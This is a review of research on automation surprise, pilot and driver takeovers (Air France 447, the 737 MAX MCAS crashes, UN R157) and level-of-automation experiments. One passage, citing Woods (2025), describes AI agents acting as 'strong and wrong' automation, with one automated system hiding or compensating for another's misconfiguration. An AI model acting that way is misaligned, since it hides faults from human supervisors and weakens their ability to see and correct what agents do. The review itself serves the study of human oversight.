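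*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) reports that the pilots in the same survey flew a median of 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one every 110 flights. Only one of the 180 surprises the pilots described had damaged the aircraft. In Brazil, 145 pilots surveyed by Albano and colleagues reported an average of two mode confusions a year, most often late in the flight. These surveys rely on memory and count only the surprises that pilots noticed, so the true rate may be higher.

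Incident reports cover the more troublesome cases. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a US database of voluntary reports for those that mentioned automation in airline incidents in 2012. Of the 558 reports they found, 234 described a surprise. In 64% of these, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed.

More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, and only 13% during cruise. Near an airport, controllers often change an aircraft's route or altitude, and pilots have to reprogram the system quickly. Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger in 213 cases. In 140 of them it was a pilot's action, but in about half of those the pilot was trying to comply with a controller's instruction. Woods and Sarter describe the general pattern as an escalation principle, in which more unusual or hurried situations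 require more monitoring and communication. A system that is awkward to operate therefore adds the most work when pilots are already busy.

Pilots don't always need to take over by hand after an automation surprise. Sometimes they can just correct the entry or choose a simpler mode. In 55% of the surprises under automatic control where Trippe and Mauro could tell how the crew recovered, the crew kept using some automation. This qualifies the advice Woods and Sarter heard from training managers, that the most important thing to learn is "when to click it off".

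### Surprise and startle

Surprise is easily confused with startle. Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues explain in *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation* that startle is an automatic bodily reaction to a sudden event, such as a loud bang, while surprise is the response to a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. A pilot who slowly realises that the aircraft is descending too steeply is surprised but may not be startled. A familiar alarm can startle a pilot who knows what it means. The two can also occur together, as when the autopilot of Air France flight 447 suddenly disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

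Startle passes quickly, but surprise can last until the person finds an explanation. Meyer and colleagues describe a 2015 simulator experiment in which Dehais and Peysakhovich tracked pilots' eyes during a conflict with the autopilot. To resolve it, the pilots only had to turn a knob to reduce the selected speed, but most got stuck. They looked from instrument to instrument too quickly to take in the relevant one, and many kept switching the autopilot off and on or turning knobs that had no effect.

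Some airlines teach pilots a routine for regaining composure before they try to solve a problem. Because earlier tests of such routines had all taken place in simulators, *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots who use one called the Reset Method. The routine may help with startle, but it can't make up for knowledge of the automation that the pilot never had.

### Complacency or sensemaking

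Researchers disagree about whether pilots are the main cause of automation surprises. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) contrasts models of individual error with models in which people and machines make sense of events together.

Parasuraman and Manzey published the main example of an individual model in 2010. In it, too much trust in reliable automation makes people complacent. Their complacency grows as long as nothing contradicts them, and they lose situation awareness. The model relies on the assumption that there is a best way to distribute attention, against which researchers can judge what the operator did.

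In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's sensemaking model, crews continually fit what they see to what they expect. They may overlook a cue because it doesn't fit their current explanation, and look for a new explanation only when the mismatch becomes large enough. The crew and the automation form one system, and a surprise is a failure of coordination between them. Whether the pilot paid proper attention matters less than what the cockpit allowed the pilot to understand.

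The models lead to different remedies. If complacency is the problem, airlines should train pilots to resist it, and designers should add alerts and checks by the other pilot. If the sensemaking model is right, crews should train with ambiguous and conflicting information so that they practise changing their minds, and more of the solution lies in design. Trippe and Mauro, for example, want displays that show the path the aircraft will actually follow, and arrival procedures that require fewer late changes. Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn what each mode controls, which data it uses, what its target is and what it does on reaching it.

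De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare the models and concluded that it supported the sensemaking model. The complacency model, as they read it, predicts that a surprise will sharply reduce trust, but 59% of the pilots said their trust had not changed. It predicts that alarms or colleagues will usually reveal the problem, but 89% said they had noticed it themselves. It also predicts that pilots will blame surprises on too much trust more often than on a lack of knowledge, but few blamed too much trust.

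This evidence is weaker than it looks because pilots can't report a surprise they never discovered, and asking them about their own experiences favours the ones they caught themselves. None of the Dutch pilots said that air traffic control had discovered the problem. In Trippe and Mauro's reports, controllers noticed the problem before the crew or at the same time in 20% of cases, and they noticed it first in 63% of course deviations. However, that sample favours incidents that controllers noticed, because reporting an incident can protect a US pilot from a penalty, which matters most when a controller has seen the deviation.

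The figures on causes can also be read another way. In 63% of the events, pilots blamed a malfunction, which de Boer and Dekker count as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems seldom fail. They report that pilots named too much trust in only 12% of cases, but that is 38 of the 315 reasons given, and 38 is 21% of the 180 events. Pilots named a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems in 19%. If that is a share of events, as the 63% is, pilots named the two causes about equally often.

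The survey therefore doesn't rule out complacency, and both processes may operate in the same cockpit. A pilot can check too little because the system is reliable and also fail to understand what a check reveals. Cases where better attention would not have been enough support the sensemaking model more strongly. Dekker describes an accident for which pilots had no appropriate training or written guidance, and which they were unlikely to have encountered before. Being less complacent would not have enabled such a crew to predict what the system was about to do.

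### Strong, silent and wrong: the Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are the best-known case of this kind. The first, near Jakarta in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killed 157 (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, use both crashes to examine what they call literal-minded automation, which takes actions that would be right if its model of the world were right but cannot detect whether it is.

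The automation was a program called MCAS, which Boeing had added to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. If the nose rose too high in manual flight, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, to push it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which on both flights falsely indicated that the nose was much too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later.

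MCAS was wrong about the aircraft's position because it relied on a faulty sensor. It was strong because its repeated stabiliser movements could overpower the pilots' controls, and silent because no display showed the crew that it was active. A wheel beside the pilots' knees turned whenever the stabiliser moved, but another system also turned it during normal flight. The faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, including a stall warning and disagreements between the speed readings, which drew attention away from the stabiliser. Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe MCAS before the first accident.

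Critics of the crews pointed to an existing checklist that tells pilots to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor if the stabiliser moves by itself. Van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) describe the heated discussion over why the pilots had apparently applied it so poorly, and warn that such actions are difficult to judge in hindsight. Mica Endsley started from the designers' responsibility in her 2019 testimony to the US House of Representatives, arguing that blaming pilots does nothing to correct the design flaws behind many accidents.

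The second accident shows that knowing about MCAS and having a checklist did not give the crew a reliable way to overcome it. By then Boeing had told airlines about the danger, and the Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor. But the stabiliser had already moved so far, and the aircraft was flying so fast, that they could not turn the wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew's actions also mattered, because they left the engines at high thrust, which made the wheel harder to turn.

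Barshi concludes from Dekker and Woods that, since designers can't prevent every error, strong automation should at least not be silent. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) similarly argues that the interface should convey what the automation is doing even when it performs as designed. Boeing went further and changed how MCAS behaves. The revised system compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and can't overpower the pilots. A display alone would have helped the crews identify the problem, but they would still have had to counteract MCAS.

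### Surprises outside the cockpit

Little of this mechanism depends on flying. Woods and Sarter found the same patterns among doctors using computer systems in critical care. Barshi imagines a person supervising a coffee maker overnight, who would need to see its current state, know which state comes next and recognise when a change has failed to happen. An alarm just before each change would help.

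Purchasing software can meet all the conditions for a surprise. Suppose the replenishment system that orders the work gloves has an ordinary mode and a promotion mode, which raises the weekly forecast from 200 boxes to 400. A colleague in marketing enters a promotion in a shared calendar, and the software changes mode by itself and displays a small "P" beside the item. Marketing then cancels the promotion by email but leaves the calendar entry. With the same safety stock, the target rises from 960 boxes to 1,760, and the order from 250 to 1,050. A buyer who assumes the system is still in its ordinary mode may learn of the change only when the lorry arrives three weeks later.

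Pilots often have only seconds to recover, but the aircraft's behaviour soon reveals the error. Because the buyer may have hours or days to cancel the order but no sign that anything is wrong, a clear notice of the mode change before the order goes out would help more than any skill in dealing with the delivery.

Surprises are harder to trace when several automated systems work together. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) presents findings by Rayo and colleagues from 18 aviation incidents and accidents. One automated system could hide another's misconfiguration, much as the level controller hid the leak in the tank, or compensate for it until the aircraft was in a state that was harder for the crew to recover from. Woods applies the term "strong and wrong" automation to AI agents, and expects their errors to have greater consequences as companies give them more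 authority.

Pilots can learn an autopilot's fixed set of modes from manuals and instructors, although courses often leave some out. An AI agent can change its plan in ways that nobody has listed, so its supervisor depends even more than a pilot does on seeing the agent's next planned actions.

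## Taking over at short notice in aircraft and automated cars

The autopilot stays on after many automation surprises, but if it switches itself off, a pilot has to fly the aircraft immediately, perhaps without knowing why it stopped. This happened on 1 June 2009 to the crew of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

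The best measurements of how people respond to a handover come from studies of automated driving. Researchers have timed thousands of people taking over the controls, mostly in simulators.

### Air France flight 447

In May 2011, recovery teams raised the flight recorders from the seabed, almost four kilometres down. The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight almost second by second from the recordings.

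The captain left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, and the copilot beside him had 6,547. They were cruising at 35,000 feet in light turbulence. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of oncoming air so that computers can calculate airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60.

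Because the speed readings no longer agreed, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the copilot took over without a reliable indication of speed. The flight controls also switched to a mode called "alternate law", which removed the aircraft's main protection against a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) and lose much of their lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

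| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot says he has the controls and pulls the nose up; the stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 s | His colleague says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 knots; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the copilot applies full thrust and pulls up |
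| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; within seconds the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops |
| About 2 min 10 s | The copilot pushes the nose down; the speed readings return and the stall warning starts again |
| About 3 min 40 s | Both copilots move their sidesticks at the same time |
| 4 min 12 s | The ground proximity warning sounds |
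| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The copilot raised the nose from around 2.5 degrees in cruise to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and lost about 50 knots. After the continuous stall warning began, he pulled up again. The horizontal stabiliser on the tail moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there, making it harder to lower the nose.

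The continuous warning lasted 54 seconds. When it stopped, the aircraft was in a much deeper stall, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The warning stopped because it needed valid measurements and the computers were rejecting the speed readings. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The recordings can't show whether the copilot reasoned this way.

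### Why the crew did not recover

The BEA attributes the accident to a succession of events. After the speed readings failed, the copilot's inputs destabilised the flight path. The crew did not connect the lost readings with the relevant procedure, which is essentially to hold a known nose angle and thrust. The second copilot noticed the deviation late, and the first copilot corrected it too little. The crew did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, and they never diagnosed the stall once it began. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned the stall warning.

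This sequence establishes what the crew did and failed to do. It is harder to explain why, and there are at least three candidates.

Poor training could explain the crew's response in the first minute, when the aircraft was still easy to save, although all three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. The captain's record also lists an exercise at 35,000 feet in 1997, while the copilots' records list no such exercise. A pilot can pass an exercise he expects and still fail to recognise the same problem at night over the ocean.

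The cockpit's design may have hindered recovery. The clearest example is the interrupted stall warning, but the interruptions began only after the aircraft was in a deep stall, so they can't have caused it. In the first minute, the crew faced a different design problem: several fault messages and conflicting speed displays. The copilot's own display became reliable only about a minute after the disconnection.

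Coordination between the copilots also broke down. The second copilot read out the fault messages in a disorganised way. Later he took over the controls without a clear announcement, and the first copilot took them back almost immediately, also without announcing it. The two sidesticks on an A330 are not mechanically linked, so neither pilot could feel the other's inputs. The second copilot had noticed the problem and correctly told his colleague to descend, but he did not get it corrected.

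These explanations are compatible, and the BEA did not choose between them. Its 41 safety recommendations covered subjects including pilot training, cockpit ergonomics and arrangements for relieving the captain. Some of the responsibility also lies outside the cockpit. According to AVweb, Airbus and Air France already knew the probes were deficient, and the European regulator had decided not to require their replacement.

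### How researchers measure a takeover

An automated car may have to hand control to the driver because it is approaching roadworks, can no longer detect the lane markings or has a fault. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control. In the loop vocabulary, the driver is on the loop at both levels, even though a level 3 driver is not expected to be watching.

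Takeover time runs from the request to take over, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit, such as a collision with a stationary car. Takeover quality is how safely the driver then handles the situation. Researchers can measure it with indicators such as how hard the driver brakes or swerves, or how close the car comes to a collision.

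Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, detects a stationary vehicle 253 metres ahead, which gives a time budget of 7 seconds before impact. If the driver brakes after 3 seconds, 144 metres remain. At a hard deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs 36.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 93 metres to stop, so it stops about 50 metres short. If the driver brakes after 5 seconds, which is still within the time budget, only 72 metres remain and the car hits the vehicle at about 62 km/h.

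### What makes drivers faster or slower

The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers at the slow end had a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, drivers who only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

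To find out what caused the differences, Zhang and colleagues first compared conditions within the same study, holding everything else constant.

| Comparison within a study | Average change in takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | More than five |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | More than five |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
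| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | More than five |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| A request instead of no request | −0.58 s | More than five |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | More than five |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

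They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. Its baseline is an urgent takeover at level 3 or above, with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no other road users to consider. The predicted time is 2.15 seconds. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the time, each factor multiplies the result instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. Holding a device has a coefficient of 0.231, and having to consider other road users has one of 0.182:

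Holding a device: 2.15 × e^0.231 ≈ 2.71 seconds

Holding a device among other road users: 2.15 × e^0.231 × e^0.182 ≈ 3.25 seconds

Much of the delay from a handheld device seems to be physical. In another study by Zhang and co-authors, drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the driving position than to perceive and process the request. Hands-free tasks that were only auditory or mentally demanding had no clear effect on takeover time, though they may still affect what drivers do next.

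Drivers take over more slowly when they have a larger time budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so. A driver with 15 seconds to spare can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel. A low average takeover time is therefore a poor design target, because it may only mean that the situations were dangerous. The same distinction may explain why they found no clear effect of age. Older people react more slowly on average, but they may choose to take over sooner than they need to.

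### Drivers who are in no hurry

Planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway, should be far more common than emergencies. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied them with 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. They were under no time pressure and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car would travel about 800 metres during the slowest takeover. Drivers who read responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

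Stanton told The Engineer, in *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, that designers need to accommodate the full range of transition times, not just the mean or median. A manufacturer who bases the lead time for routine handovers on emergency experiments would hurry drivers who could safely take longer. But the driver who took 25.7 seconds may not have needed that long, since there was no deadline and little reason to hurry.

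Letting drivers set the pace of a takeover also seems to improve their driving afterwards. Alexander Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reports no large after-effects on driving when people took over in their own time, even after a secondary task. Almost all the earlier studies he reviewed, in which the system set the pace, had found that driving got worse.

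### From holding the wheel to controlling the car

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how long this deterioration lasts in *Transition to manual*. Their participants travelled along a simulated motorway at about 70 mph while the automation steered and kept its distance from other cars. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another when drivers had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. Each time, the driver had to steer and control the speed for at least a minute before the automation took over again.

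In the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. They then made many, and the car moved about more in its lane. Their steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise, during which the car travelled more than a kilometre. In the drive where the automation switched off because they were looking away, their gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. When it switched off at regular intervals and they could expect it, they kept their eyes on the road more steadily.

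The 40 seconds is not a fixed human limit. Eriksson points out that the system gave no advance request to take over, so drivers also had to work out what had happened. His own results suggest that drivers who choose when to take over can avoid much of the instability. Merat and colleagues' result is most relevant to handovers that the driver did not ask for or expect, such as those caused by a failure.

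A driver can take hold of the wheel within two or three seconds and still not know whether there is a lorry in the next lane. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, produced for a British driverless car project, describes a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than people who had been driving manually. The review attributes this to reduced situation awareness. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments in which drivers with little time to take over and a high workload responded quickly but dangerously, for example by braking or steering severely.

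A fast takeover can still be a wrong one. The copilot of flight 447 had the controls almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected, but he then pulled the nose up when holding it steady would have kept the aircraft safe. In purchasing, a click on "reject" likewise shows only that the buyer responded, and not whether the decision was right, even though a buyer usually has more time to think.

### What a takeover request can do

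A good takeover request gets the driver's attention and helps them understand why they need to take control. Sound and vibration get attention better than a dashboard light, which a driver who is reading can easily miss. Once a request includes sound or vibration, further refinements save little time. Zhang and colleagues found that indicating the direction of the hazard did not shorten the average takeover, although it might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

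One of Eriksson's experiments supports this possibility. He tested four levels of information on a head-up display, which projects into the driver's view of the road, as drivers decided whether to slow down or change lanes. The extra information did not speed up their first response, but it helped them interpret the situation and choose an action, a benefit that measuring only takeover time would have missed.

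Giving drivers information before a takeover request can also help. Eriksson cites a 2013 study by Beller and colleagues in which drivers who could see how reliable the automation was at that moment responded to a failure 1.1 seconds faster on average. They had some warning that they might soon have to intervene, which the crew of flight 447 lacked. Zhang and colleagues think manufacturers would gain more from preparing and training drivers, and from longer-range sensors, than from new kinds of signal.

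### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Drivers in a simulator are in no physical danger, so they may feel less urgency and respond more slowly than they would on a road. Other features of the experiments probably make them faster. Participants know they are in a study of automated driving, and many take over several times in a session. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, the requests came 30 to 45 seconds apart. A commuter who has not had a takeover request in six months lacks this recent practice, and the one-second difference between a first and a second takeover suggests that it matters.

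Eriksson compared his simulator results with those of a separate group who drove a Tesla Model S on public roads. The two distributions of takeover times were very strongly correlated (r = 0.97). This supports using simulators to study how takeover times vary, but it doesn't show that the times themselves were the same, because the correlation could have been just as high if every driver on the road had taken twice as long. The comparison covered only drivers who were watching the system during uneventful handovers, so it can't validate the simulator results for emergencies or for people reading a newspaper.

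The averages also omit the most dangerous cases, drivers who never responded, because they had no takeover time to include. The published means are therefore too low. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and that nobody should use their results to set a generally safe time budget.

### The ten-second rule

Regulators have had to decide how long a car should wait for its driver to take over. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, governs automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane without the driver's supervision. When such a system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins to do so, unless there is a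 severe failure.

The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the maximum to 130 km/h, and it took effect in January 2023. At a constant speed, the car covers this distance in ten seconds:

At 60 km/h: 60 / 3.6 × 10 ≈ 167 metres

At 130 km/h: 130 / 3.6 × 10 ≈ 361 metres

If the driver does not respond and the car then brakes at a moderate 4 m/s², it needs another 163 metres to stop. It therefore has to detect a problem more than half a kilometre ahead to give the driver the full ten seconds and still stop in time.

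Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review. They also cite earlier reviewers who considered ten seconds adequate, and others who thought less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. But some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took much longer than ten seconds, and Merat and colleagues' drivers had barely begun to correct their steering by then. The rule protects the slowest drivers by making the car stop if they don't respond in time. It gives less protection to a driver who takes the wheel after four seconds without understanding the traffic, because the automation then switches off.

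The regulation partly addresses this by requiring that, when a driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car also confirm that they are attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze. This check provides better evidence than hands on the wheel alone, but a driver can look at the road without yet understanding what is on it.

The regulation also requires on-board displays that the driver is using for other purposes to switch off automatically when the demand to take over begins, according to a copy published by MarkLines, an information service for the car industry. This stops a film on the dashboard screen but doesn't affect a newspaper or phone in the driver's hand, and holding a device delayed takeovers far more than a hands-free visual task did.

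## Experiments on how much automation an operator can supervise

In most takeover studies with cars, drivers have handed over all of the driving. Since the 1990s, researchers have also compared arrangements that automate only part of a task, to find out how much of it people can hand over and still take back when the automation fails.

### A navigation task with an expert system

*The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, which Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, is one of the earliest experiments to compare levels of automation. Participants made navigation decisions of the kind a car driver faces, at one of five levels of control. At the lowest level, they decided alone. At the other four, they had an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. The system recommended an option and they chose at the second level, it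 acted if they consented at the third, and it acted unless they vetoed it at the fourth. The fifth level was full automation.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide without it. They took longer to decide after full automation than after working alone, and times for the intermediate levels generally fell in between. Situation awareness followed a matching pattern and was lowest after full automation. Participants had still noticed the facts, but they had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant for their decision.

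The out-of-the-loop problem may have other causes besides the faded skills and lapses of vigilance that Bainbridge described. Operators may trust the system too much, lose feedback they used to get, or take in information passively instead of working with it. Skills have little time to fade in a short experiment, and Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely cause of the lower awareness.

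Someone who chooses a route has to compare the alternatives and work out where each one leads. Someone monitoring the system can follow its choice without doing this, and has to start from scratch when the system stops. People also tend to remember things better if they produced them than if they only read them, which psychologists call the generation effect. In the glove example, a buyer who worked out last week's order by hand probably remembers that 400 boxes are on their way, while one who watched the software place the order may have seen the number without thinking about it.

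*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes a similar benefit in simulated combat flying. When the computer located and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon, pilots responded faster in monitoring than under full automation. They also tracked more accurately than without automation.

A later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber complicates this account. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, they varied who generated the options, who selected one and who carried it out. Participants had better situation awareness when the computer selected the option, but they recovered worse from failures when it had been carrying out the actions. Keeping people involved in decisions may therefore not be enough if they also need practice carrying them out.

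### The lumberjack effect

Such experiments led researchers to propose that more automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Christopher Wickens and his co-authors call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of software that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. With a more automated version, surgeons should work faster and more accurately when the software is right, but their performance should suffer more when it is wrong.

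In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors combined 18 experiments to test the idea. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, which rises if the machine does more within a stage of the work or takes over a later stage. They also ranked the conditions on each outcome, and treated two conditions as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. If there are no ties:

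Tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment has three conditions, and performance after a failure gets worse with each step up in automation. In all three pairs of conditions, the one with more automation has worse performance, so tau is −1. If the one with more automation has better performance in one pair, tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33.

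| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |

There is strong evidence for the benefit in routine work, but weaker evidence for the losses. Only nine experiments made people take over by hand, and five of those found that people did worse with more automation. The method also ignores the size of an effect, so a delay of two seconds counts as much as a delay of twenty, and an experiment too small to detect a difference counts the same as one where there was no difference.

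The losses became marked when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Six experiments compared conditions on both sides of this boundary. Their average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six contributed to the −0.90, and both came from the research group of co-author Dietrich Manzey. It is plausible that the losses grow at this boundary, because people no longer have to work out what to do, but two experiments are too few to establish that they do.

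Onnasch and her co-authors found no level below which automation brought benefits without costs, so they questioned the common advice to choose a medium level. They recommended that people who may have to take over stay involved, to some extent, in both choosing and carrying out actions.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that these results apply to complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone but students. One of the four had military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. On their own, the four gave little support for the trade-off.

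In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a test with eight licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, following a procedure either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. During the test, a valve failed to close. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the trade-off predicts that it falls. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the fault.

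Other simulator studies had already made Jamieson and Skraaning sceptical of the trade-off. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 2009 experiment in which automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers identified 17 probable cases of operators falling out of the loop, but did not find the deterioration they expected. They also tried to assign levels of automation to six realistic scenarios from a 1998 study, but could justify almost any classification, depending on how they counted the activity of the plant's many automatic devices. This is a problem for designers, who can't apply the trade-off to a plant without knowing how automated it is.

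Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 study did not properly test the trade-off, which concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice. In the study, a valve failed while the computer support kept working, and more support might well help crews deal with a faulty valve. Skraaning and Jamieson answered in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly, and reviewed three aviation events that do not fit the narrow definition. The 737 MAX supports their argument, since MCAS followed its programming but acted on false sensor data. However, the objection to the 2020 study still has force, because the support system in that study did not mislead the crews about what to do.

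The critics also rejected the measure of situation awareness, a questionnaire in which operators judged after each scenario how important various readings had been. Someone can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. A more common method is to pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask operators what the readings are. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their questionnaire because it had detected differences between scenarios in another experiment, but that doesn't establish that it measures awareness of the plant's current state.

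The operators' own ratings fitted the trade-off better, because they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed, but experienced operators may notice difficulties while they can still compensate for them. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether crews gained anything from automation that they might lose in a failure.

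### Why the results differ

Expertise may be the explanation, since most of the laboratory participants were students. But in a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, professional pilots using a decision aid for flying in icing conditions did better when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong. Tao (2021) studied emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that a high level of automation led to good performance and a lower workload, but also lower situation awareness. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tested novices on common control-room tasks, then repeated the work with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator and considered the earlier findings further validated. Results from novices can therefore be informative, although the NRC's check did not establish whether experts recover better from failed automation.

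Teamwork might help a crew handle failures, because one operator can catch what another misses. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed an earlier simulator study for the French electricity company EDF in which participants worked alone. These participants also handled failures no worse with more automation. However, most were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they did not have to use the computer support, so the study is only a weak test of whether teamwork matters. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* (2024), Cooke argues that researchers should examine how several people and machines respond to a failure together.

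Failures can be unrealistic even in a realistic simulator. The nuclear crews worked through a procedure with no separate task competing for their attention, and every scenario included a similar valve fault. After the first fault they may have expected another, whereas a real crew might go years without one. Many laboratory experiments share this weakness because they also include several failures in one session.

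The small number of crews also limits the experiment's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if that difference is at least about 1.16 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. If that standard deviation were 30 seconds, automation would have to delay the crews by about 35 seconds on average. Two of the four earlier experiments with non-students were also small, one with six participants and the other with three in each condition.

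Low statistical power could explain why the nuclear study found no harm to performance, but not why situation awareness rose. The credibility of that rise therefore depends mainly on whether the questionnaire is a valid measure of situation awareness. A trade-off is still more plausible than no trade-off, but nobody can predict its size in a particular control room from the present evidence.

### Whether experience prevents automation bias and complacency

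People can also go wrong while the automation is still running, by following its bad advice or failing to check it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on both problems and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for the operator's attention. Complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as novices, and automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias.

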